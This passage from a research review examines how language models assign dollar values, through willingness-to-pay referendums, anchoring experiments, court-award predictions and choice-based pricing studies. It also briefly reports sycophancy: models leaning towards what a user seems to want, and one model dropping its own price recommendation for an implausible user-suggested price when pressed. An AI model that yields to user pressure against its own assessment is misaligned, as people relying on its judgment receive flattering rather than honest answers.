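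The models' rankings are much closer to people's than their dollar values are. The rank correlation with the human means, calculated from the table, is 0.87 for Sonnet 5 and 0.80 for Terra, where 1 would be an identical order. This is consistent with the view that a model can have a sensible ranking and an arbitrary dollar scale, but it isn't strong evidence of a value ordering, because much of the ranking is easy to guess from the descriptions. Cleaner water is better than dirtier water, and most households care more about their own river than a distant one.

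The results also count against unit-price scaling. A model that multiplied a remembered price per square mile by area would value the whole region at about 25 times the local watershed. Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement at $1,463 for the region and $1,155 for the watershed, only 27 per cent more for the region.

Alexander and Kling mention a learned rule of thumb, a share of income with a discount for distance, which is harder to rule out. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest models' estimates imply income elasticities of 1.0 to 2.2. An elasticity of 1 means willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, as it would under a fixed share. A remembered sum that ignores income would give 0, and surveys of people usually find values well below 1. So neither a fixed sum nor a fixed share fits all the estimates.

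A slightly more complicated rule could still fit. Suppose a model sets aside $25,000 for necessities and spends a fixed share of the remainder on clean water. When income rises from $35,000 to $75,000, the remainder rises from $10,000 to $50,000, so WTP rises fivefold, an elasticity of about 2.1. The elasticities are also somewhat uncertain, because some of the votes at the two incomes were collected a week apart, and the companies could have changed the models in between while keeping the same names.

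### The stated maximum and the vote

Changing the question's format is one way to look for recall, and here it produced a large contradiction. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had used an open-ended question to ask the four older models for the highest annual tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should pay in each of the same nine scenarios. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. In the referendum, Haiku voted yes at $3,000 every time for a household with an income of $75,000. That tax is about two to five times the maximum Haiku had given for the higher-income household.

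The open-ended answers were also unstable. Letting the models reason before naming a figure, instead of giving only a dollar amount, raised Haiku's answers by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. For Haiku, this was about as large as the difference between its lowest and highest medians across the nine scenarios, a factor of 2.9.

One explanation for the contradiction is that a model asked an open-ended question recalls a typical sum. Household bills often come to between a few hundred and a couple of thousand dollars a year, and a model that has to name a tax could settle on such a figure without weighing the policy. In the referendum, the prompt supplies the number, so the model doesn't need to recall one. This would explain why Haiku's stated maximum had so little influence on its votes, and it would mean that the maximum was a poor measure of how much Haiku valued the policy.

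*Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (Lee, 2026) offers some evidence that models answer with typical sums. Lee bought a gold-tone necklace for $2.43 and asked models to estimate its price from photographs. When the photograph showed only the jewellery, Claude Fable 5 put it at $19 on average, GPT-5.6 at $31, Grok 4.5 at $33 and Kimi K3 at $46. Lee considered $15 to $40 a plausible retail price, and the first three models' estimates were in that range every time. They gave the usual price for this kind of necklace, which is sensible because a photograph can't show that the buyer paid less.

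The typical sum also changed with the setting. The four models gave estimates 1.9 to 3.3 times as high when a photograph showed the same chain worn with a tailored blazer. Written descriptions had a similar effect. All six models that Lee tested this way gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high for a formal setting as for a recycling yard, although the two descriptions also described the earrings slightly differently. So a price that changes with the details of a case may still be recalled, if the details only change which typical price the model recalls. However, Lee asked what the necklace costs, not what it is worth to anyone, and a typical price is the right kind of answer to a question about cost.

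The contradiction could also come from a bias towards voting yes. Models tend to agree with what a user seems to want, and a proposal to clean up a river is easy to agree with. Alexander and Kling always listed No before Yes and have not yet tried the reverse order, so they can't tell whether the order or the wording raised the share of yes votes. A habit of voting yes would fit Haiku's votes well, but not those of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which rejected high taxes for a distant watershed and accepted them for the household's own. Either those two models had a bias that depends on the good being valued, or they did value the local watershed at close to $3,000 or more.

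Finally, the older models may have no settled value for clean water and instead produce one that depends on how the question is asked. The effect of reasoning on the open-ended answers supports this. *STONIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside money, comparing three ways of measuring which values a model favours. In one example, GLM-4.7 rated one response to a situation highest, chose a different response when it had to pick between two, and wrote about safety and control when it answered in its own words.

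Of these explanations, the yes-bias seems the most likely for Haiku's votes, because it voted yes all 600 times, with no sign of any price. Typical sums and unstable values are both plausible explanations for its open-ended answers, and both may be true, since a model without a settled value would probably be more likely to fall back on a typical one. Sonnet 5 and Terra, the two models with the most orderly votes, were not part of the open-ended round, so it is unknown whether they would also contradict themselves. A test would be to ask each for its maximum and then, in separate conversations, have it vote on taxes of half and double that sum.

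An early informal test also found that answers depend on what else is in the conversation. *Does Chat-GPT display 'Scope Insensitivity'?* asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that makes each affected employee lose a day of work a week. With each question in a separate chat, the model gave the same answer whenever more than 25 per cent of staff were affected. It also gave nearly the same answers when affected staff couldn't work at all. With all the questions in one chat, its answers rose with the size of the problem. A scope test in a single conversation can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is, because the model can fit each answer to its earlier ones.

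Lee found the same tendency in a much newer model. Claude Fable 5 priced the necklace 3.3 times as high with the blazer as in the recycling yard when the two photographs were in separate conversations, but only about 1.5 times as high when both were in the same one.

### Numbers in the prompt

Numbers other than a model's earlier answer can also influence its next answer. In a referendum question, the stated tax could suggest what the policy is worth. If a model's valuation rose by as much as the tax, its votes would not vary with price, giving a flat curve like Haiku's. An open-ended question avoids this, but any figure in the description of the good could still act as an anchor, as a claimed sum might in a court case.

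Researchers usually measure this with an anchoring index:

Anchoring index = (answer after high number − answer after low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

Suppose a model values a statistical life at $11 million after reading the number 15 million, and at $9 million after reading 5 million. The index is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answer moved as far as the number did.

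Early experiments found widespread anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with high or low hints, and the higher hints produced higher answers in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the usual human anchoring index as 0.4 to 0.6 and reports that most of the models it tested anchored at least that much. Larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, anchored less.

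How strongly a model anchors appears to depend heavily on whether it already knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on two kinds of quantity. For general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0. For invented quantities, which no training text could have covered, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be rational when the model has no other information. People, by contrast, anchor considerably even when they have some relevant knowledge.

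The newest models look resistant in a similar test, but the questions were again ones they could answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5, and told the models that a random-number generator had produced them. The index, which Jhang calculated with logarithms, was about 0.95 for the small model Qwen3-8B and close to 0 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol could answer many of the questions, so its low index may reflect knowledge more than general resistance to anchors.

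A model's resistance to anchors may depend on its confidence, whether or not it is right. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that confidently wrong models resist anchors as well as accurate ones do. A model that confidently recalls $7.4 million as the Department of Transportation's figure could therefore resist anchors as well as one that recalls the correct figure.

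These results suggest that anchoring will vary from one good to the next, although none of the experiments measured it for dollar values of life or privacy. If a model reliably recalls the VSL, an unrelated number in the prompt should barely change its answer. A leaked medical file is more like Bose's invented quantities, because the model may have no settled figure for it. If the prompt mentions that the hospital has 50,000 patients or paid a $2 million fine, those numbers could influence the price. The same model might then seem unaffected by anchors when it values a death and very sensitive to them when it values a leak, even if its concern for deaths is no more consistent than its concern for privacy.

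Experiments with ordinary prices also show large differences between models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing problem, 20 times with each of two anchors. The anchoring index was 13 per cent for GPT-4o and 6 per cent for GPT-4.5, and the other three models gave the same answer every time. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models haggled with each other over a price, with the sellers instructed to use anchoring. Anchoring influenced the outcome, as it does with people.

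Pressure from the user can strengthen the effect of a suggested price. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), a user suggested a selling price and then asked "Are you sure?" about the model's own recommendation. Claude often switched to the user's price, even an implausible one, while ChatGPT revised its answer more cautiously. A researcher who mentions an official figure and then questions a model's valuation might therefore be measuring how easily the model changes its answer under pressure.

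Longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), where anchoring was the only bias tested that consistently moved models in the same direction as people. Having the models restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the result just missed statistical significance. Reasoning models have been found to anchor less than others, but that may be because they know more of the answers.

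The outcome may also depend on how the researcher sets up the test. To illustrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) builds 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by varying the model, the system prompt, the distance and placement of the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers. A control for anchoring therefore needs to use the same model, wording and placement as the valuation question.

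*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* also reports that high anchors pull models' answers more than low ones do. A changed-reference test that replaces $14.2 million with $7.1 million could therefore move the price less than one that replaces it with $21.3 million, even if the model treats both figures as equally authoritative. Running the test and its control with both lower and higher figures would help separate this asymmetry from the model's response to the published figure.

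## Predicting court awards for violated rights

The European Court of Human Rights has publicly set monetary awards for thousands of violations of people's rights. It hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, for example by detaining someone unlawfully or failing to investigate a killing. When it finds a violation, Article 41 of the Convention allows it to order the state to pay the victim. Part of the payment can be for non-pecuniary damage, which covers distress, humiliation and other harms besides financial loss. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict these awards.

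The Court sets each award "on an equitable basis", considering the violation, the applicant's situation and economic conditions in the country. It has no formula or published tariff, unlike the funds and statutes that fix a sum in advance. A model would therefore have to remember the award in the case itself, or the usual awards in similar cases, rather than one official figure.

The European Court of Human Rights often awards nothing. In 58 per cent of the zero awards that Pu and colleagues collected, the Court considered the finding of a violation enough, and in another 36 per cent the applicant had not claimed non-pecuniary damage. *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye*, an example of the first kind, joined 239 applications over convictions for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The convictions rested decisively on the use of an encrypted messaging app. The Court found violations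 but awarded no money for non-pecuniary damage, an outcome that would be hard to guess from the facts alone.

### What the models saw

The benchmark contains 14,575 English-language judgments from the Court's public database, sorted by date. Pu and colleagues used the oldest 70 per cent, up to July 2019, to train simple statistical methods, and the next 10 per cent to tune them. They tested every method on the remaining 2,897 judgments, dated from December 2021 to March 2026.

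For each case, Pu and colleagues gave a language model the country, the year, the articles violated, some economic statistics and the judgment's account of the facts. They withheld the sum the applicants had claimed, the government's reply, the Court's reasoning on compensation and the order to pay. The model had to predict the total award in euros, regardless of how many applicants shared it.

Splitting the cases by date keeps the later awards out of the data used to fit the statistical methods, but language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 may have been trained on many of the test judgments. Pu and colleagues did not check. A low error would therefore have been ambiguous, because the models could have been recalling awards rather than predicting them. A high error shows that the models were not accurately reproducing whatever judgments they had been trained on.

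### Larger errors than a constant guess

The first three rows of the table show methods that don't use a chat model. One always predicts €3,200, the median award in the training cases. Another is a tree model, which combines many small if-then rules learned from earlier awards. The third finds the 20 earlier cases with the most similar wording and predicts their median award. The last column gives the rank correlation between the predictions and the real awards.

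| Method | Mean error (€) | Median error (€) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always €3,200 | 11,006 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Tree model | 9,881 | 2,315 | 0.53 |
| Median of 20 similar cases | 10,226 | 3,200 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 25,438 | 4,800 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, worked reasoning | 16,266 | 5,000 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, worked reasoning | 10,782 | 4,500 | 0.18 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4's mean error was more than twice that of guessing the same amount for every case. A prompt that led it through the case step by step cut the mean error by about a third, mostly by preventing very large errors. One answer in 20 was off by more than €104,000 without the reasoning and by more than €72,000 with it, while the median error hardly changed.

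Judging by the method based on 20 similar cases, a model that remembered the Court's past awards and answered with the usual one for similar cases should have a mean error of about €10,000. GPT-5.4's error was well above this, so either it doesn't remember the awards well or it doesn't use them well. The results for the Qwen3.5 models are also evidence against accurate recall. With worked reasoning, the mean error was €10,782 for the smallest model, €12,905 for a larger one and €19,080 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Larger models usually memorise more text, so if recall were producing the good predictions, the larger models should have had smaller errors. Even the smallest model's result was not reliably better than the constant guess.

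A model can therefore be unable to reproduce a price scale that is entirely public, probably because the individual figures are seldom repeated. Thousands of documents give the unemployment rate or the VSL, while an individual award may appear only in the judgment and a few reports about it.

The mean errors need careful interpretation because a few cases affect them strongly. Only 118 of the test awards were above €50,000, but they account for just over half of the tree model's total error. Zero awards make up a third of the test cases, and GPT-5.4 almost never predicted one correctly. This is understandable, since the reason for a zero award was usually in the part of the judgment the model wasn't given.

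Awards of zero also make the rank correlations hard to interpret. Suppose one applicant suffered badly but received nothing because they made no claim, while another suffered less and received €3,000. A model that ranks the first case higher has ranked the harms correctly but the awards incorrectly. So GPT-5.4's correlation of about 0.25 is poor evidence that it misjudges which violations are worse. Pu and colleagues ran each language model only once, so small differences between prompts may be noise.

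### Adding claims, reasoning and earlier cases

Pu and colleagues also tested agents, language models that could look up legal notes and earlier cases over several steps before answering. With the standard information, the agent built on Qwen3.5-Plus had a mean error of €18,220. When it could also read the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation, but not the final sum, its mean error fell to €8,810. With the same additions, the mean error of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 fell from €16,571 to €8,819.

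Most of the improvement probably came from recognising zero awards rather than from pricing the harm better, although a claim can act as an anchor. Without the extra documents, MiniMax's agent overestimated the 953 zero awards by an average of €21,977, which contributed about €7,230 to its mean error over all 2,897 cases. With the documents, both agents identified zero awards almost perfectly. This would explain over 90 per cent of MiniMax's improvement of €7,752, so its estimates of the positive awards can have improved only a little on average.

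With the extra documents, the Qwen agent predicted the exact award in 1,083 cases, but about 950 of those were zeros. It matched only about 130 of the 1,944 positive awards, or 7 per cent, even though it had read the claim and the Court's reasoning.

One version of the test included up to five similar earlier cases in the prompt, with their awards and the Court's reasons. This helped some models and hurt others. The error of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from €16,748 to €11,674. GPT-5.4's error rose from €16,266 to €22,051, but its median error rose only from €5,000 to €5,500, so a few very large predictions probably caused most of the increase. GPT-5.4's errors can't come only from failing to recall the Court's awards, since it also made errors when the prompt included suitable examples.

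An early experiment had suggested that examples would be enough for accurate predictions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain*, gave GPT-4 the compensation from five Taiwanese judgments about lost fingers and asked it to estimate five more. It got three exactly right and missed the other two by NT$10,000 each, on awards of NT$250,000 and NT$260,000. The prompt supplied the price scale, so GPT-4 could interpolate between the examples and needed little recall. It also failed a scope test, valuing the loss of a thumb, index finger and middle finger at NT$260,000 but the loss of those three plus the ring finger at NT$250,000. Five cases about fingers are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Strasbourg cases differ from one another in many more ways.

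### Exact matches

Without worked reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right sum in 200 of the 2,897 test cases. Almost all of these 200 cases had positive awards, so the model exactly matched about 10 per cent of all positive awards. With worked reasoning, it gave the exact sum in only 69 cases, although its mean error was smaller.

Some of the 200 may be recalled from particular judgments. The prompt for worked reasoning included an instruction not to take cues from the awards in named cases. Exact matches became rarer under that prompt, as they would if GPT-5.4 had set aside sums it remembered. But telling a model to ignore what it knows often fails, as GPT-4o's economic forecasts showed, and the exact matches have a simpler explanation. Three-quarters of the test judgments came from three-judge committees, which can decide repetitive cases under settled case law, so the same round sums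 probably recur often. A model that answers €5,000 or €7,500 will sometimes be exactly right without remembering the case.

The near misses fit this second explanation. GPT-5.4's answer was within 50% of the true award, exact matches included, in 1,086 cases without worked reasoning and 1,050 with it. With reasoning, many answers no longer matched the award exactly but the answers were about as close overall, as would happen if the model replaced familiar round sums with sums adjusted to the case.

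A better test is to compare judgments from before and after a model's training data ends. If the model had memorised individual awards, exact matches for positive awards should be much rarer among the later judgments.

### Ninety applicants at €5,000 each

Pu and colleagues give two answers from Qwen3.5-Plus as examples of wrong scaling. In a case with 90 applicants, the model predicted €450,000, but the total award recorded in the benchmark was €12,500. In another with 195 applicants, it predicted €1,500,000, but the recorded total was €7,500.

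The first prediction is exactly €5,000 for each of the 90 applicants. This is also the median of the positive awards in the training cases, so the model may have recalled a typical award for one person and multiplied it by 90. Pu and colleagues conclude only that the model scaled the sum with the number of applicants, and €5,000 is round enough that the model could have arrived at it without recalling any award. The prediction is wrong by a factor of 36. If the model did recall a typical award, the error came from multiplying it, because the Court sometimes makes a single award to a whole group.

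The second prediction was probably close to correct. The case number belongs to a judgment about Russia's punishment of people who criticised the war in Ukraine, as the references in McGonagle's *New judgment finds systematic violations of freedom of expression and media freedom* (2025) show. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), the Court's reasoning awards €7,500 "each", or whatever smaller sum an applicant had claimed. For 195 applicants that comes to as much as:

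195 × €7,500 = €1,462,500

The model's €1,500,000 is within 3 per cent of this maximum. The order at the end of the judgment gives the €7,500 without the word "each", which may be why the benchmark recorded that sum as the total. European Pravda's *ECHR rules in favour of Novaya Gazeta against Russia* (2025) correctly reported up to €7,500 for each applicant.

Unit-price scaling was the right method here because the Court had used it too. The model could have learned the unit price from the judgment, from the news, or from earlier awards against Russia, since the Court says it followed its practice in similar cases. It could also have guessed a round total. It is unclear which of these happened, but the prediction shows that a model can reach a plausible total without having read it anywhere.

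The apparent labelling error alone adds about €515 to the model's mean error over the 2,897 cases. Nearly half of the test cases have more than one applicant, so a few similar errors could make models that multiply correctly look much worse than they are. But mislabelled totals are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's poor performance. Its median error, which a few wrong labels would barely change, was also larger than that of the constant guess. And in a subset of 1,000 test cases chosen to resemble the earlier ones, with far fewer large groups, its mean error with worked reasoning was €10,754, compared with €9,752 for always guessing €3,200.

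Predicting what a court will award is also a different task from saying what a violation is worth. A model can succeed at the first task by recalling the right award, and it could predict every award perfectly while ranking the harms differently. To test for a link between the two tasks, a researcher could describe an unlawful detention without mentioning any court, ask the model what payment would make up for it, and check whether the answer contains the same errors as the model's estimates of what the Strasbourg court usually awards.

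## Prices inferred from everyday choices

In five studies, language models chose between routes, hotel rooms, flights or small discomforts, and the researchers inferred prices from those choices. The models never stated a price, but most of the goods have published prices or survey values that could have been in the models' training data.

### An hour on the road

Yan and colleagues took their thirteen routes from a survey of drivers that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. They varied the traveller's wage, sex, age, education and reason for the trip, and collected 60 rankings from GPT-4o for each combination. With the survey's original routes and tolls, the rankings implied that an hour saved was worth $7.92 on average. The surveyed drivers had valued it at $6.02 to $10.56, adjusted for inflation.

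GPT-4o's valuations rose only slightly with income. The last column of the table shows the US Department of Transportation's rule for local personal travel, which is half of hourly income.

| Hourly wage | Value implied by GPT-4o's rankings | Half the wage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $6.74 | $7.50 |
| $25 | $7.80 | $12.50 |
| $35 | $8.38 | $17.50 |
| $50 | $8.77 | $25.00 |

Under the department's rule, the value of an hour would more than triple between the lowest wage and the highest. GPT-4o's valuation rose by 30 per cent, and was also less sensitive to income than people's valuations are. GPT-4o evidently didn't apply the rule, though it may well be able to recall it.

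The tolls on offer had a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues made five more menus with higher tolls, based on tolls on express lanes in California. The table shows what their regressions imply for one traveller, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is on a business trip.

| Average price of an hour saved on the menu | Value implied by GPT-4o's rankings |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (the original survey) | $8 |
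| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The last five menus differ only in the size of the tolls, which are five times as high on the last menu as on the $9.70 one. If GPT-4o had ranked the routes in the same order every time, the inferred value of an hour would have been five times as high too, because the same rankings would have implied a willingness to pay five times as much. If it had used a fixed price for an hour, remembered or not, the inferred value would have stayed about the same. The value rose about fourfold, so GPT-4o's rankings depended much more on the tolls' relative sizes than on their dollar amounts.

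The design contributes to this. Six of the thirteen routes are slower or more expensive than another route and have no advantage over it, so any sensible ranking puts them below that route, however much an hour is worth. People's implied valuations also rise with the prices on offer, as Yan and colleagues point out. But the close match with the human survey is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o saw the same menu as the people, and a menu with modern tolls would have given a value several times higher.

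### A hotel room in Hong Kong

Reusens and colleagues based their 240 pairs of rooms on a survey of Hong Kong hotel guests that Masiero and colleagues published in 2015. The table compares the survey's results with the valuations implied by three models' choices. All values are in Hong Kong dollars per night.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
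| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Beer and wine in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued club access and free cancellation far more than people did, and valued the view and a higher floor less. People ranked the view first, while every model ranked club access first and cancellation second. A model that had recalled the survey's results would not have produced this order.

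Besides the survey, a model could also have learned prices for these features from hotel listings. Hotels often list the same room at a refundable and a non-refundable rate, and charge more for a better view. But Llama's figures are still hard to explain this way. The two rooms in a choice never differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so a value of HK$1,874 is higher than any premium the model was offered.

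Information about the user could produce far more extreme values. When the prompt described a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company would pay for everything, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Choosing comfort is reasonable when someone else is paying, but it makes the coefficient on price almost zero, and dividing by it gives an absurdly large value. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so its choices contained no information about the value of anything else.

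Examples of past choices also strongly affected the valuations. After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the value of club access was 6 to 10 times as high, depending on the model. Three examples in which the user had chosen the cheaper room generally lowered the valuations, but a single clear example of thrift raised most of GPT-4o's valuations.

A model that adapts to its user may still have stable values, so it is more worrying when a model's values shift after a change that should make no difference. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Gemini's barely changed. Gemini's values were also the steadiest when the researchers paraphrased the question, whereas some of Llama's became negative.

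Longer descriptions also raised the models' valuations. Removing the prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the club's value for all three models. Adding a sentence about beautiful boats and sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Some of the change is legitimate, though, because a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not.

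Changing the currency had less effect. With prices in US dollars, most valuations were similar after conversion, which suggests that the choices did not depend on particular numbers such as 1,600 or 2,400. A value ordering would explain this, but so would the model having learned how much more hotels usually charge for each feature.

### Waiting, walking, hunger and pain

In *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), six models accepted or refused cash on a user's behalf. In return, the user would wait longer for an appointment, walk to a different address, go hungry until a late food delivery arrived, or receive a painful but harmless electric shock. The offers ranged from €0.10 to €1,000, and each model answered each offer five times. The inferred price is the offer at which the fitted probability of acceptance is 50%. This is the payment required to put up with something,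 which is usually higher than the willingness to pay (WTP) to avoid it.

| Model | One-hour wait | 5 km walk | One hour hungry | Shock at half of the user's pain limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
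| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The US health department's official price for an hour of someone's unpaid time is $20.27 in its 2026 figures, and every model accepted much less. Of the four, the shock comes closest to having no published price. Four models accepted the shock for a few euros, perhaps because the prompt described a social science experiment, where small payments are common.

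The price of an hour's wait differs by a factor of 55 between Gemini and Claude. The order of the prices also differs between models, which it would not if they shared a ranking and had merely recalled different sums. GPT-4o's price for the shock was far higher than its price for anything else, while Claude's was lower than its prices for the other three. Five of the six models did set a higher price on an hour of hunger than on an hour in a waiting room, which seems sensible.

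Llama and Gemini would also accept about €1 for a wait of up to five hours. For Llama, that rules out unit-price scaling, which would put five hours at nearly €5. Gemini may have been scaling a unit price, since €1 is about five times its price for one hour. Both valuations are poor, because few people would wait five hours for €1.

Small changes to the question shifted the prices considerably. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek's from €1.82 to €4.41. Language had the largest effect. Claude's price was €11.09 in English, €29.99 in Dutch and €5.94 in Chinese. Llama's was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it refused every amount up to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues found that the differences between languages did not follow the cost of living, as they might if each language led a model to recall prices from the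 countries where people speak it. In one case, a single extra space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no, even with the randomness in its output turned off.

### Refusals at round sums

Some models accepted offers just below and just above €10, €100 or €1,000 but refused the round sum. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama when the user had to wait for food.

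Suppose a model accepts €91 for an hour's wait, and also €110, but refuses €100. Neither a value ordering nor a remembered price explains the refusal. A preference for more money over less would lead the model to accept €100 if it accepts €91, and so would a rule of accepting any offer above a remembered price. The refusal must depend on something other than the amount, and the obvious candidate is how the amount is written.

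The prompt gave every offer in euros and cents. The offers rose in steps of roughly 10 per cent, which gives awkward sums such as "91 euros and 20 cents", but a round sum would appear as "100 euros and 0 cents". The models may therefore have reacted to the zero cents rather than to the roundness of 100. Offers of exactly €90 and €110 would help distinguish these explanations.

Llama's price of €0.96 may have a similar cause, because the model switched from no to yes at about one euro, where the offer stops beginning with "0 euros". The price was exactly €0.96 whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and whether the user was a man or a woman. If Llama was reacting to the zero, its price is very stable but is almost no evidence of what an hour of waiting is worth.

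Most of the models also refused money for nothing, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, they often replied that the offer was suspicious. People sometimes turn down free money for the same reason, so the refusals aren't necessarily mistakes.

Letting the models reason before they answered removed many of their refusals of round sums and free money. It also lowered the price of an hour's wait for all six models, with the largest drop for Mixtral, from €7.95 to €0.55. The breaks at round sums disappear with reasoning, which suggests that they come from a quick reaction to the text rather than a considered policy about money.

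### How formatting changes the price

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024, since revised with newer models) measures the effect of written form more systematically. Four open models chose between two flights, such as a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability of Meta's Muse Glimmer choosing the cheaper flight from 44 to 53 per cent. Adding five blank lines lowered that probability from 92 to 59 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 12B.

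When several details change at once, their effects depend on one another. For Muse Glimmer, raising the price of the $200 flight to $350 lowered the log-odds of choosing it by 3.25. After ten small edits to the wording and layout, such as "is priced at" for "costs", the same price rise lowered them by only 2.50. To divide the credit fairly, Mohammadi uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a change's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. If the ten edits counted as a single change, there would be only two orders:

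Shapley value of the price rise = (−3.25 − 2.50) ÷ 2 ≈ −2.9

Counting each edit separately requires 2,048 versions of the question. Mohammadi repeated the calculation for sixteen pairs of flights. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits combined received more credit than the $150 price change in half the pairs. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits combined in three-quarters of the pairs.

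This doesn't mean the models ignored the prices. In the ten pairs where one flight was at least as good on both price and time, and better on one of them, every model chose that flight with a probability above 90 per cent. Formatting matters most when the choice is close, but those are the choices that determine the exchange rate between time and money.

Mohammadi calculated that exchange rate for all 64 combinations of six formatting edits, none of which changed a word. The last column shows the value under the original format when the prompt also described the user as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices.

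| Model | Original format, $ per hour | Lowest of 64 | Highest of 64 | Budget-conscious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.59 | 52.33 | 59.85 | 30.84 |
| Muse Glimmer | 60.85 | 54.88 | 85.52 | 46.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.94 | 48.50 | 54.80 | 25.33 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.83 | 45.97 | 55.19 | 24.83 |

For three of the models, formatting changed the value by no more than about 20 per cent, which is small compared with the effect of language on the price of a wait. Muse Glimmer's highest value, however, was 56 per cent above its lowest.

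Most of the values are close to $50, which may reflect the experiment's design more than the value of time. The two fares differ by $150 and the two travel times by three hours, which implies a price of $50 an hour. A model that gives "cheaper" and "faster" equal weight will appear to value an hour at $50, regardless of its preferences about flying. Mohammadi notes that the arithmetic doesn't force this result, so the result still describes how the models respond.

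The other two products support this explanation. The hotels differ by $90 in price and six miles in distance from the city centre, or $15 a mile, and the models' median values range from $13 to $17. The smartphones differ by $300 in price and 384 gigabytes in storage, or 78 cents a gigabyte, and the medians range from 68 cents to $1.03. The models are unlikely to have remembered, or independently arrived at, the ratio in the design for all three products. GPT-4o's rankings of routes similarly followed the prices on the menu.

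If that is right, these models are using a rule that needs no published price. They compare the options and give each advantage a certain weight. The dollar value then comes mostly from how far apart the researcher set the options. A simple check would be to double the difference in fares and see whether the implied value of an hour rises to $100.

### Twenty-eight models booking a room

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), the largest of these studies, gave 28 models from eight companies 3,600 choices among rooms at 179 real New York hotels, then repeated each question with the options in a different order. Five small models chose the first room listed 88 to 100 per cent of the time.

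For 20 of the others, Kireyev could calculate a reliable value for one extra point of review score on a ten-point scale, for a room at $250 a night. The values run from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. Even the lowest is above the range found in most published studies of human bookings, which is between $0 and about $60 a point. However, those studies used different methods, and nobody has yet given people the same choices.

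Models from the same company can value the same thing very differently. GPT-5.4 values a review point at $107, its smaller version, Mini, at $222, and the smallest, Nano, at $500. More capable models chose more consistently, but across all the models capability had no clear relation to how much they would pay for quality. If the values came from a published figure, the more capable models, which usually recall more, should have had values closer to one another.

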